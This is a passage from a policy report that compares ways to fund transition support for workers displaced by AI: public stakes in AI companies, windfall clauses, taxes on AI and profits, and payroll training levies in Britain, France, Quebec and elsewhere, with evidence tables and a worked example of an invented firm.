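| Plan | Trigger | What the public gets | Who receives the money | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not specified | Whatever policymakers and AI companies agree to put in | Every American citizen | Discussion paper from April |
| Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | AI sales of $200 million a year | Half of the company's shares, once | Everyone in America, through payments and public services | Bill introduced in June |
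| Byrne's National AI Dividend Fund | Public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company | A share of the resulting gain | The British public, through a permanent fund | One MP's suggestion from August |

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as early and exploratory. Moneywise reports that the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fill its proposed fund, which is the hardest question. The fund could invest in firms that adopt AI as well as firms that sell it, which is an advantage because stakes in AI companies alone would not capture what other employers save by replacing staff with cheap AI. By August, the company had moved on to giving grants to 14 outside projects, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

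Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* describes a Financial Times report of 2 July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately discussed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. OpenAI executives suggested that other AI developers could do the same, but there is no sign that any agreed. Days later, President Trump hinted at a "contribution" from AI firms but gave few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*).

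Senator Bernie Sanders would make the contribution compulsory and ten times as large. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies would have 90 days to hand over the shares, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. They would also have to split off any other business, so a search company, for example, would give up half of only its AI arm. Future companies would owe the tax once their sales reached the threshold.

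Companies would pay the tax in new shares rather than cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so an investor who owned 1% would then own 0.5%. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed a tax of this kind before Sanders introduced the bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they cite as precedent a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds.

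*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The division is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. But half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI would be worth only about $0.9 trillion at the valuations above, which would pay about $136 per person a year. Most of the $7 trillion would have to come from larger companies such as chipmakers and cloud providers. The total therefore depends on how much of those companies counts as AI, and they would have an incentive to understate that part.

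Roll Call (2026) judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders, Kelly and Casar will probably all have to reintroduce their bills in January. Public stakes have some support in the industry. Osmonbekov reports that Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake, but according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, he did not agree to 50%.

Alex Bores, a New York politician, has proposed an AI dividend, but no legislature has adopted it. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, quotes Bores as saying that in AI policy even the questions are "up for grabs". A dividend of $1,000 a year for each American would cost $340 billion annually, five times Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026.

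In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), Liam Byrne, a Labour member of the British parliament, argues that Britain should expand its existing Sovereign AI Fund and take a share of the gain when public help creates private value. Electricity is the clearest example. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to join the British grid, and Byrne says that firms such as Microsoft are being offered connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up some shares to connect years earlier. The plan also has a political purpose. Only 7% of the British public expect society to share AI's benefits fairly, and Byrne fears that an American-style backlash would slow the use of AI.

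Byrne's trigger is easier to defend than a tax on every large AI company because both the company and the government get something. But it would raise money only where the government had something scarce to sell. A company could also sell AI to employers across Britain from data centres abroad and owe the fund nothing.

### When the money arrives

AI may displace workers before it makes its developers profitable, a problem for any policy that shares profits. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 despite its rapid growth. A charge on profit would have raised nothing from that quarter, while a 5% stake would have been worth about $50 billion.

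Shares hold value in a loss-making year because investors expect profits later, so a fund can raise money now by selling some of its shares to buyers willing to wait for those profits. Sanders made a similar point to the Senate on 1 June, calling stock "far more valuable" than profits as something to tax, according to Thomson Reuters.

A fund that sells shares to make its payments gradually loses its stake, however. Many AI companies pay little or no dividend, so Sanders's fund would have to sell about 5% of its shares each year. It would start with half of each company and own about 30% after ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that the fund could sell shares regularly without diluting its influence, but that is true only while its stake is much larger than it needs for control.

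Share prices can also collapse. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, and a fall of that size would cut a $1,000 payment to less than $250. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear such losses. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose income.

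AI shares would be most likely to collapse if AI disappointed, in which case fewer people would lose their jobs to it. If AI replaced workers quickly and its developers kept much of the gain, a public stake would grow in value as the need for transition funding grew, unlike the revenue from a payroll levy. The main exception would be if AI became so cheap that it displaced many workers but earned its developers little.

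### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has the longest-running public fund that pays everyone. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and residents, including children, have received a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund now has over $89 billion and paid $1,000 a person in 2025.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how Alaska's dividend affected work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Because all Alaskans became eligible at once, they compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed Alaska's before the payments began. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people in work but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that the money let some people work fewer hours, while the extra spending created jobs in shops and services.

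This is good evidence that a modest payment to everyone does not make people stop working. It is weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on. Alaska's small, oil-dependent economy is also hard to match with a mix of other states. A national dividend might create fewer jobs than Alaska's, because much of the money would come from other Americans buying the fund's shares.

Paying everyone is also an expensive way to help displaced workers. A bookkeeper who lost a $50,000 job would get $1,000, or 2% of the lost pay, and the employer's shareholders would get $1,000 each too. Full wage insurance for 500,000 people would cost $5 billion, one-seventieth of the $350 billion that Sanders's fund is meant to pay out each year. The bill would let the government spend some of the money on health care, education and housing, but it does not reserve any for people who have lost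 their jobs.

A universal payment requires no proof that AI took someone's job. It would also help if AI left too few jobs for retraining to be worthwhile, though it would have to be many times larger than Alaska's dividend.

### Enforcement and investment

A company could try to escape a windfall clause by booking its profits in a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole group. It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. Paying the money to shareholders first would be illegal if the clause was binding, because a company must allow for its debts before it pays dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure what would happen if a company refused to pay. A firm that earned 2% of world output could outspend any distributor of the money in court and lobby lawmakers to release it from the clause.

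Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report on how to hold AI companies to their missions, observes that the leading companies all claim to "benefit humanity". That promise is even weaker than a windfall clause, which would at least give a named body a sum of money to sue for. A public stake is safer still, because once a fund holds the shares, it does not have to collect anything.

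Investors might avoid a company that had signed a windfall clause in favour of a rival that had not. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares that rank behind those of new investors, who would then not bear the cost. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies racing to develop powerful AI. It finds that companies would gain from signing a clause in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is dangerous, since a smaller prize gives everyone less reason to cut corners on safety. No company seems to have signed one, which suggests that the model leaves out something important, perhaps that managers and investors expect to win.

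The worry about investment is stronger for Sanders's bill because of its threshold. Consider a start-up worth $4 billion with AI sales of $199 million. Another $1 million of sales would bring it to the threshold and cost its owners half the company, or $2 billion, so they would be better off if it stopped growing. Supporters can fairly reply that a one-time tax cannot discourage past investments. But the bill also covers future companies, whose investors would expect to lose half their stake if the company succeeded. A public share that rose gradually with sales, as the windfall clause's payments do with profit, would avoid the sudden loss.

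Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. This would stop existing companies from avoiding the tax by moving only on paper, but founders could still start new companies abroad.

### Who controls the fund

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. These goals conflict, because blocking a product that would put many people out of work would also reduce the value of the shares that pay everyone's dividend. Voters who received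 the dividend might come to prefer weaker regulation of AI.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a voluntary deal between companies and the White House would be worse because the public would probably get shares without votes, a later president could give the shares up, and outsiders would not know what the companies had received in exchange. They call such deals a form of corruption. That is a strong word for something that has not happened, but the secrecy is a reasonable concern. Fortune (2026) adds that the government already owns shares in private companies and that the income is not set aside for a specific purpose. Without a law to reserve it, money from AI shares would be treated the same way.

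Even a law may not be enough to protect payments to the public. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget shortfall in Alaska, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the funding for the Permanent Fund dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, and legislators now argue over the payment every year. The constitution protects the fund's savings but not the dividend. Savings need protection as well as payments. Malaysia's training agency, for example, invested unspent levies without proper oversight.

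Countries without large AI companies would get nothing from the American plans, because Sanders's fund would pay only Americans. A windfall clause could pay people anywhere, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider its main advantage over national taxes, but that advantage is still only theoretical. Other governments could buy AI shares for a public fund, as Norway's oil fund does with companies around the world. But they would pay the market price, so they would gain only if AI companies did better than investors already expect.

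## The instruments compared

Training levies have decades of results to examine, but nobody can yet judge windfall clauses, public stakes or taxes on AI use by their results. The table assesses eight levy-funded schemes against the four tests. "Causal" marks a result from a natural experiment, and "Matched" marks a comparison of trainees with similar people. Unmarked results are descriptive.

| Scheme | Take-up | Capture | Earnings | Administrative burden |
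|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, apprenticeship levy | Payers spent about 30% of their credit in 2018/19 | Half of starts are by people aged 25 or over; deadweight not measured | Levy's effect not measured | Light to collect; firms' costs not measured |
| Quebec, 1% rule | 68–70% of small firms complied, 87–88% of larger ones | Causal: exempted firms cut classroom training by 7 to 10 points, and informal training probably rose | Law's effect not measured | Heavy enough that the government exempted smaller firms twice |
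| France, personal accounts | 1.39 million courses in 2024, a third bought by jobseekers | Causal: providers kept about half of each extra euro of subsidy | No comparison group | 3% running costs, plus fraud |
| France, career-change leave | One worker in 1,800 | Mostly clerical, sales and service staff | 59% in a related job after six months; no comparison group | 9% running costs |
| Malaysia, employer accounts | Half of the smallest registered firms made no claim in the 1990s | Agency invested RM3.77 billion of unspent levies | Not measured | Fast approvals in the 1990s |
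| Singapore, pooled levy | Every employer pays; small firms train less | Not measured | Not measured | Very light to collect |
| South Africa, sector authorities | 13% of small firms use accredited training, 44% of large ones | Large unspent surpluses | Matched: any gain in employment was gone by the second year | Up to 15 cents per rand of grants |
| California, training tax | 335 unemployed trainees, 53,067 existing staff | Firms with over 250 staff employ 58% of trainees | Matched: 6% higher pay for existing staff | 18 cents per dollar committed to training |

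Only two of the 32 cells rest on causal evidence. Both concern capture, and both findings are unfavorable. Britain's cells have no label because the comparison of levy payers with non-payers was too flawed to count.

The evidence on earnings is the weakest. American-style sector programmes have the best results, but nobody has tested paying for them with a levy.

The evidence on take-up is clearer. Large firms claim more than small ones wherever employers have to apply for the money. France's personal accounts, where the credit belongs to the worker, are the only instrument through which displaced workers buy a large share of the courses.

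### What the cross-country reviews found

*International Evidence Review on Co-funding for Training* (Marsden and Dickinson, 2013) identified 40 schemes in 24 countries that use subsidies, tax breaks or levies to get employers to share the cost of training. It found evaluations of only 18 schemes, and few of the evaluations had a control group. The British government commissioned the review to help it design its own scheme.

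Where researchers did look for deadweight, they often found a lot of it. In Austria, 70% of the companies that received a tax credit for apprentices created no additional places. Almost two-thirds of Dutch companies would have run the same training without their tax credit. Marsden and Dickinson also found that subsidies paid through employers did little or nothing for people with low qualifications, even when the government targeted them. The bias towards better-qualified staff was strongest where firms paid a penalty for not training, which fits what happened under France's old duty to spend.

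Some schemes raised training. A subsidy led Danish firms to take on about 7% more apprentices, though only in offices, manufacturing and trade. When South Korea cut its levy rate, the share of companies running training programmes fell significantly. This is weak evidence that the levy had been working, because other things may have changed at the same time.

Marsden and Dickinson find that the more narrowly a government targets a training subsidy, the more it has to check, and that the checking deters small firms. Firms also adjust their training to fit the eligibility rules. The Netherlands once gave employers a larger tax deduction for training workers over 40. Employers trained more of them but postponed courses for people just under 40, so training fell overall. A subsidy for staff "at risk from AI" would invite a similar response, because employers would decide which staff to describe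 that way.

The reviews also weaken the usual reason for having a levy. The World Bank's *Training levies*, a 2003 note by the economist Amit Dar, treats the free-rider problem as one of the main principles behind such schemes. Yet in an English survey of more than 60,000 businesses, only 1% said fear of poaching had kept them from training staff, according to the OECD's *Why and how should enterprises be supported?* That figure leaves out firms that train staff but spend less because some will leave, but it suggests that poaching rarely stops a firm from training at all.

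### One firm under each instrument

The newer instruments have no record, so the best way to compare them with a levy is to work through the same case under each. An invented British firm has 1,000 staff paid an average of £40,000, for a total pay bill of £40 million. It replaces 300 of them with AI that costs £4 million a year. The pay bill falls by £12 million to £28 million, and profit rises by £8 million after the cost of the AI.

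| Instrument | Yearly amount before | Yearly amount after | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British levy | £185,000 | £125,000 | The 300 earned the firm's average wage |
| Levy of 1% of all pay | £400,000 | £280,000 | No allowance and no cap on pay |
| Quebec's 1% rule | £400,000 that the firm must spend on training | £280,000 | The firm pays the state only what it fails to spend |
| 3% tax on AI spending | nothing | £120,000 | The supplier passes on the whole tax |
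| 10% automation tax | nothing | £400,000 | Inspectors can tell that the AI replaced people |
| 2% surtax on added profit | nothing | £160,000 | The firm keeps the whole saving, and the tax office can measure it |
| Windfall clause | nothing | nothing | The AI supplier earns less than about $117 billion a year |
| Public fund owning half of the AI supplier | nothing | £400,000 | The supplier keeps a fifth of the £4 million as profit |

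The last line is generous, since AI companies such as Anthropic are still reporting losses. The fund would also hold the £400,000 as a claim on the supplier's profits and might not receive it in cash for years. It would get none of the firm's own £8 million gain.

Under the British levy, the 300 get nothing. The £125,000 goes into the firm's account, and the firm can spend it only on people it employs, apart from any share it transfers to another employer. Automating therefore reduces the firm's training budget per person only slightly, from £185 to £179 for each of the 700 who remain.

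The figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If the 300 were clerical staff on £27,000, the levy would fall only to £144,500, and the added profit would be £4.1 million, so the surtax would raise £82,000. The tax on AI spending would still raise £120,000. If the price of AI then fell thirteenfold, as it has recently done each year for a fixed level of ability, and the firm used no more of it, the tax on AI spending would raise about £9,000. The levy would not change, and the surtax would raise more because the firm would save more.

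But if rivals automated too and the firm had to pass three-quarters of its £8 million saving on to customers, the surtax would bring in only £40,000. Added profit would also be difficult to measure, because profits rise and fall for many reasons and the firm would have an incentive to attribute any increase to something other than automation. An ordinary tax on all profits would avoid that problem.

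None of the new taxes would raise enough from the firm to retrain the 300 workers it sheds. In the first year, the tax on AI spending would raise £400 for each of them, and the surtax £533. Training at Per Scholas, the New York IT trainer, cost a net $4,459 a person, and France's career-change leave costs about €30,000. Ten years of the tax on AI would raise £4,000 for each worker if the price of AI held steady, but the workers need the money in the first year. A transition fund therefore depends on contributions from firms that have not replaced anybody, and a levy on every large pay bill collects from more of those firms than a tax on AI does.

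### Where the money comes from

A government has to decide where the money comes from and who controls the spending, and it can combine these choices in almost any way. For example, a tax on AI could fund accounts that employers control.

The main objection to a payroll base is that it shrinks when firms automate. When the invented firm cuts its staff by 30%, its levy falls by 32%, just when 300 people need help. The loss for the country as a whole depends on whether and where those people find work. If they find similar jobs at other large employers, the levy raises as much as before. If they move to firms with pay bills under £3 million, their wages drop out of the levy even though they are working again. If they stay out of work, the levy loses revenue and they lose their pay.

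It is uncertain how far the base will shrink. Bloomberg Tax cites a 2024 report in which the Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's budget forecaster, expected tax revenue to fall if AI pushed people out of work permanently or into worse-paid jobs. The office also thought that AI might create enough new tasks to offset the loss. In either case, lost levy revenue would be a small part of the problem. The invented firm would save about £1.6 million a year in employers' National Insurance on the 300 workers, compared with £60,000 in levy.

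Governments could respond to a shrinking base by raising the rate. *Levying Up* (2025), from the Fabian Society, a British think tank, proposes a rate of 0.7% for large employers and a lower threshold of £1 million, though the proposal is meant to increase investment in skills, not to make up for automation. If the firm paid 0.7% on payroll above £1 million, it would owe £189,000 after automating, slightly more than it pays today. A similar firm that had kept all 1,000 staff would owe £273,000. Raising the rate would therefore cost employers that kept their staff more than similar employers that automated.

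The other objection is that a levy makes labour more expensive and so encourages automation. Ziderman lists both this and lower wages as risks of payroll levies, but any part of the levy that employers pass on through lower wages does not raise their labour costs.

Even if wages did not fall, the effect would be small at British rates. The levy adds £200 to the cost of a £40,000 worker, while the AI that replaces the worker costs about £13,300. A 3% tax on the AI would add £400. Neither would change this firm's decision, though either could matter for a task where people and software cost nearly the same. The levy would add to other taxes on work, which rose across OECD countries in 2025 (Coates, 2026, *Taxes on labour continue to rise across OECD countries*).

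The newer bases have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Revenue from them grows as firms automate, but nobody knows how fast, and falling prices or a bad year for profits could empty the fund. This uncertainty also matters for training, since the OECD's *Incentives for SMEs to invest in skills* finds that more small firms take part in a scheme when its funding is certain.

Payroll levies are steadier, but the reviews disagree about how steady. A 2019 OECD review of training incentives describes a levy as an automatic stabiliser, because it keeps funding training in bad years. But Marsden and Dickinson point out that levy income rises when firms hire and falls in a recession. A levy can therefore act as a stabiliser only if the fund saves in good years, and few funds have done this well. Malaysia had to suspend its levy in 1998. The British Council's *Skills Levies in Africa* lists surpluses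 among the main difficulties of African funds, and employers tend to see a large reserve as proof that they are paying too much. A fund that relied on AI revenue would need an even larger reserve, so it would face this complaint more often.

### Who decides how to spend it

The main reason to let employers choose the courses is that they know what their work requires. But in the OECD's case studies of firms, many struggled to assess systematically which skills they needed, and only a few offered training to staff whose jobs were at high risk of automation.

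Some employers spend levy money on training they would have to provide anyway. Italian firms pay their levy into about 20 funds run by employers and unions, and the OECD reports that much of the money pays for health and safety courses that the law already requires. Australia tried a version of the train-or-pay rule in the early 1990s, at 1.5% of payroll for larger employers. Some of the money went on executive training with a recreational element, and the industries that had trained least before the rule barely changed. The government suspended the scheme in 1994 and abolished it in 1996.

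When workers control the training money, they can keep it after leaving a job, but they are easier to cheat. In 2000 the British government launched individual learning accounts and kept checks on course providers to a minimum so that new ones would join. Some providers bought people's account numbers and taught them nothing. Fraud and abuse accounted for £97 million of the scheme's £290 million cost before it closed. Scotland and Wales later ran similar accounts with strict vetting, and their experience suggests that governments can keep fraud low if they pay for the checks. High prices are harder to prevent, as France's accounts showed.

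Industry and regional bodies have done best at reaching small firms. Ireland's Skillnets programme groups employers into networks, 55 of them at the time of Marsden and Dickinson's review. Each network works out what its members need, buys courses by competitive tender, and sells places to members at a reduced price. A national payroll levy matches the firms' contributions. About 94% of the member companies were small, because the networks handled the paperwork. However, the networks needed full-time staff, and yearly budgets pushed them towards short courses. Most members thought the training had made them more productive, but nobody measured whether it had.

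These bodies are less suited to moving people between industries. A fund run by accountancy firms has little reason to pay for a bookkeeper to become a care assistant, and the OECD warns that employer-run levies can overlook such moves. To address this, South Africa sends a fifth of its levy to a national fund, although that fund has also had problems.

The state can pay for anyone, including people without an employer. Denmark's job rotation scheme helps jobseekers and firms together. An unemployed person fills in for an employee who is away on a course, and the employer gets a subsidy for the replacement's wages. A Danish evaluation found a modest gain, with replacements moving into regular jobs two to three weeks sooner than they otherwise would have. The effect was strongest for low-skilled people. The scheme has shrunk from 80,000 full-time places at its peak to about 1,100, mostly because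 unemployment fell.

State control also carries a risk, because the money depends on each year's budget. *Time to activate labour market policies* (2025), by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, argues that training programmes for jobseekers can raise earnings, but finds that many OECD countries have cut spending on them in recent decades.

### What a new tax would fix

A tax on AI or profits would avoid the problems of taxing pay. Replacing staff would not reduce the tax's revenue, less of the cost would probably come out of wages, and highly automated firms with small payrolls would contribute.

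A levy on AI companies might also weaken other employers' sense that the money belongs to them. The OECD's *Funding of apprenticeship and the levy in England* (2018) reports that large employers said they intended to use their levy accounts if they possibly could, which is not how firms treat an ordinary tax. If AI companies paid and nobody had an account, other employers would have a weaker claim to the money. AI companies might make claims of their own, for example by pressing the fund to pay for courses in their products. The New York Fed's retraining study found that more general courses paid off better, which is a reason to resist that pressure.

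Levying tokens instead of wages would not fix faults in how a fund spends its money. An employer that claimed a grant for a course it had already planned would create the same deadweight. French course providers would have no reason to charge less if an AI company were paying. A short-course subsidy limited to people in work, like Britain's, would still exclude the 300.

A new tax would not protect the money from being diverted either. The British Council cites National Insurance, which began as a charge to pay for specific benefits, as a tax that gradually lost its earmark. California's training tax kept its earmark, but its spending shifted from displaced workers to existing staff. An AI fund that accepted applications from employers could shift in the same way. Reserving a fixed share for people without jobs, and publishing how many of them found work, would make such a shift harder to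 hide.

### The case for a levy

The best argument for training levies is that they already exist, while Congress has not passed any of the bills to tax AI. Britain's levy raises about £4 billion a year through a payroll system that employers already use, which makes collection cheap. The OECD says levies put little strain on public budgets, but warns that the cost of running the fund can be considerable. Employers tend to accept levies once they can see a benefit. The British Council found that most of the African levies it examined were acceptable to the people involved, and Malaysian business associations defended theirs even after a scandal at the levy agency.

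Steady funding has not always led to more training. The Fabian Society judges that the British levy has failed on all of its aims, and calculates that employers' investment in training in England has fallen by £9.5 billion in real terms since 2017. The Learning and Work Institute puts the fall at 23% since the levy began, according to the Career Development Institute's *Economic growth hit by declining employer investment in training*. The fall began before the levy, and firms may be spending less partly because online courses are cheaper.

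A levy would make a better transition fund if part of it went to people without an employer. Like South Africa, Côte d'Ivoire offers a precedent. It has set aside about 30% of its levy, after firms take their own share, for training proposed by charities, local communities and informal workers. A tenth of Britain's levy would be £400 million a year, enough for 80,000 people to take a £5,000 course. A 3% tax on AI sales in Britain would raise as much only if those sales exceeded £13 billion a year.

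Large employers would object, since a firm like the one in the example would lose £12,500 of the £125,000 in its account. But the government could start with the hundreds of millions of pounds of levy money that the Treasury holds back, which employers can't currently spend.
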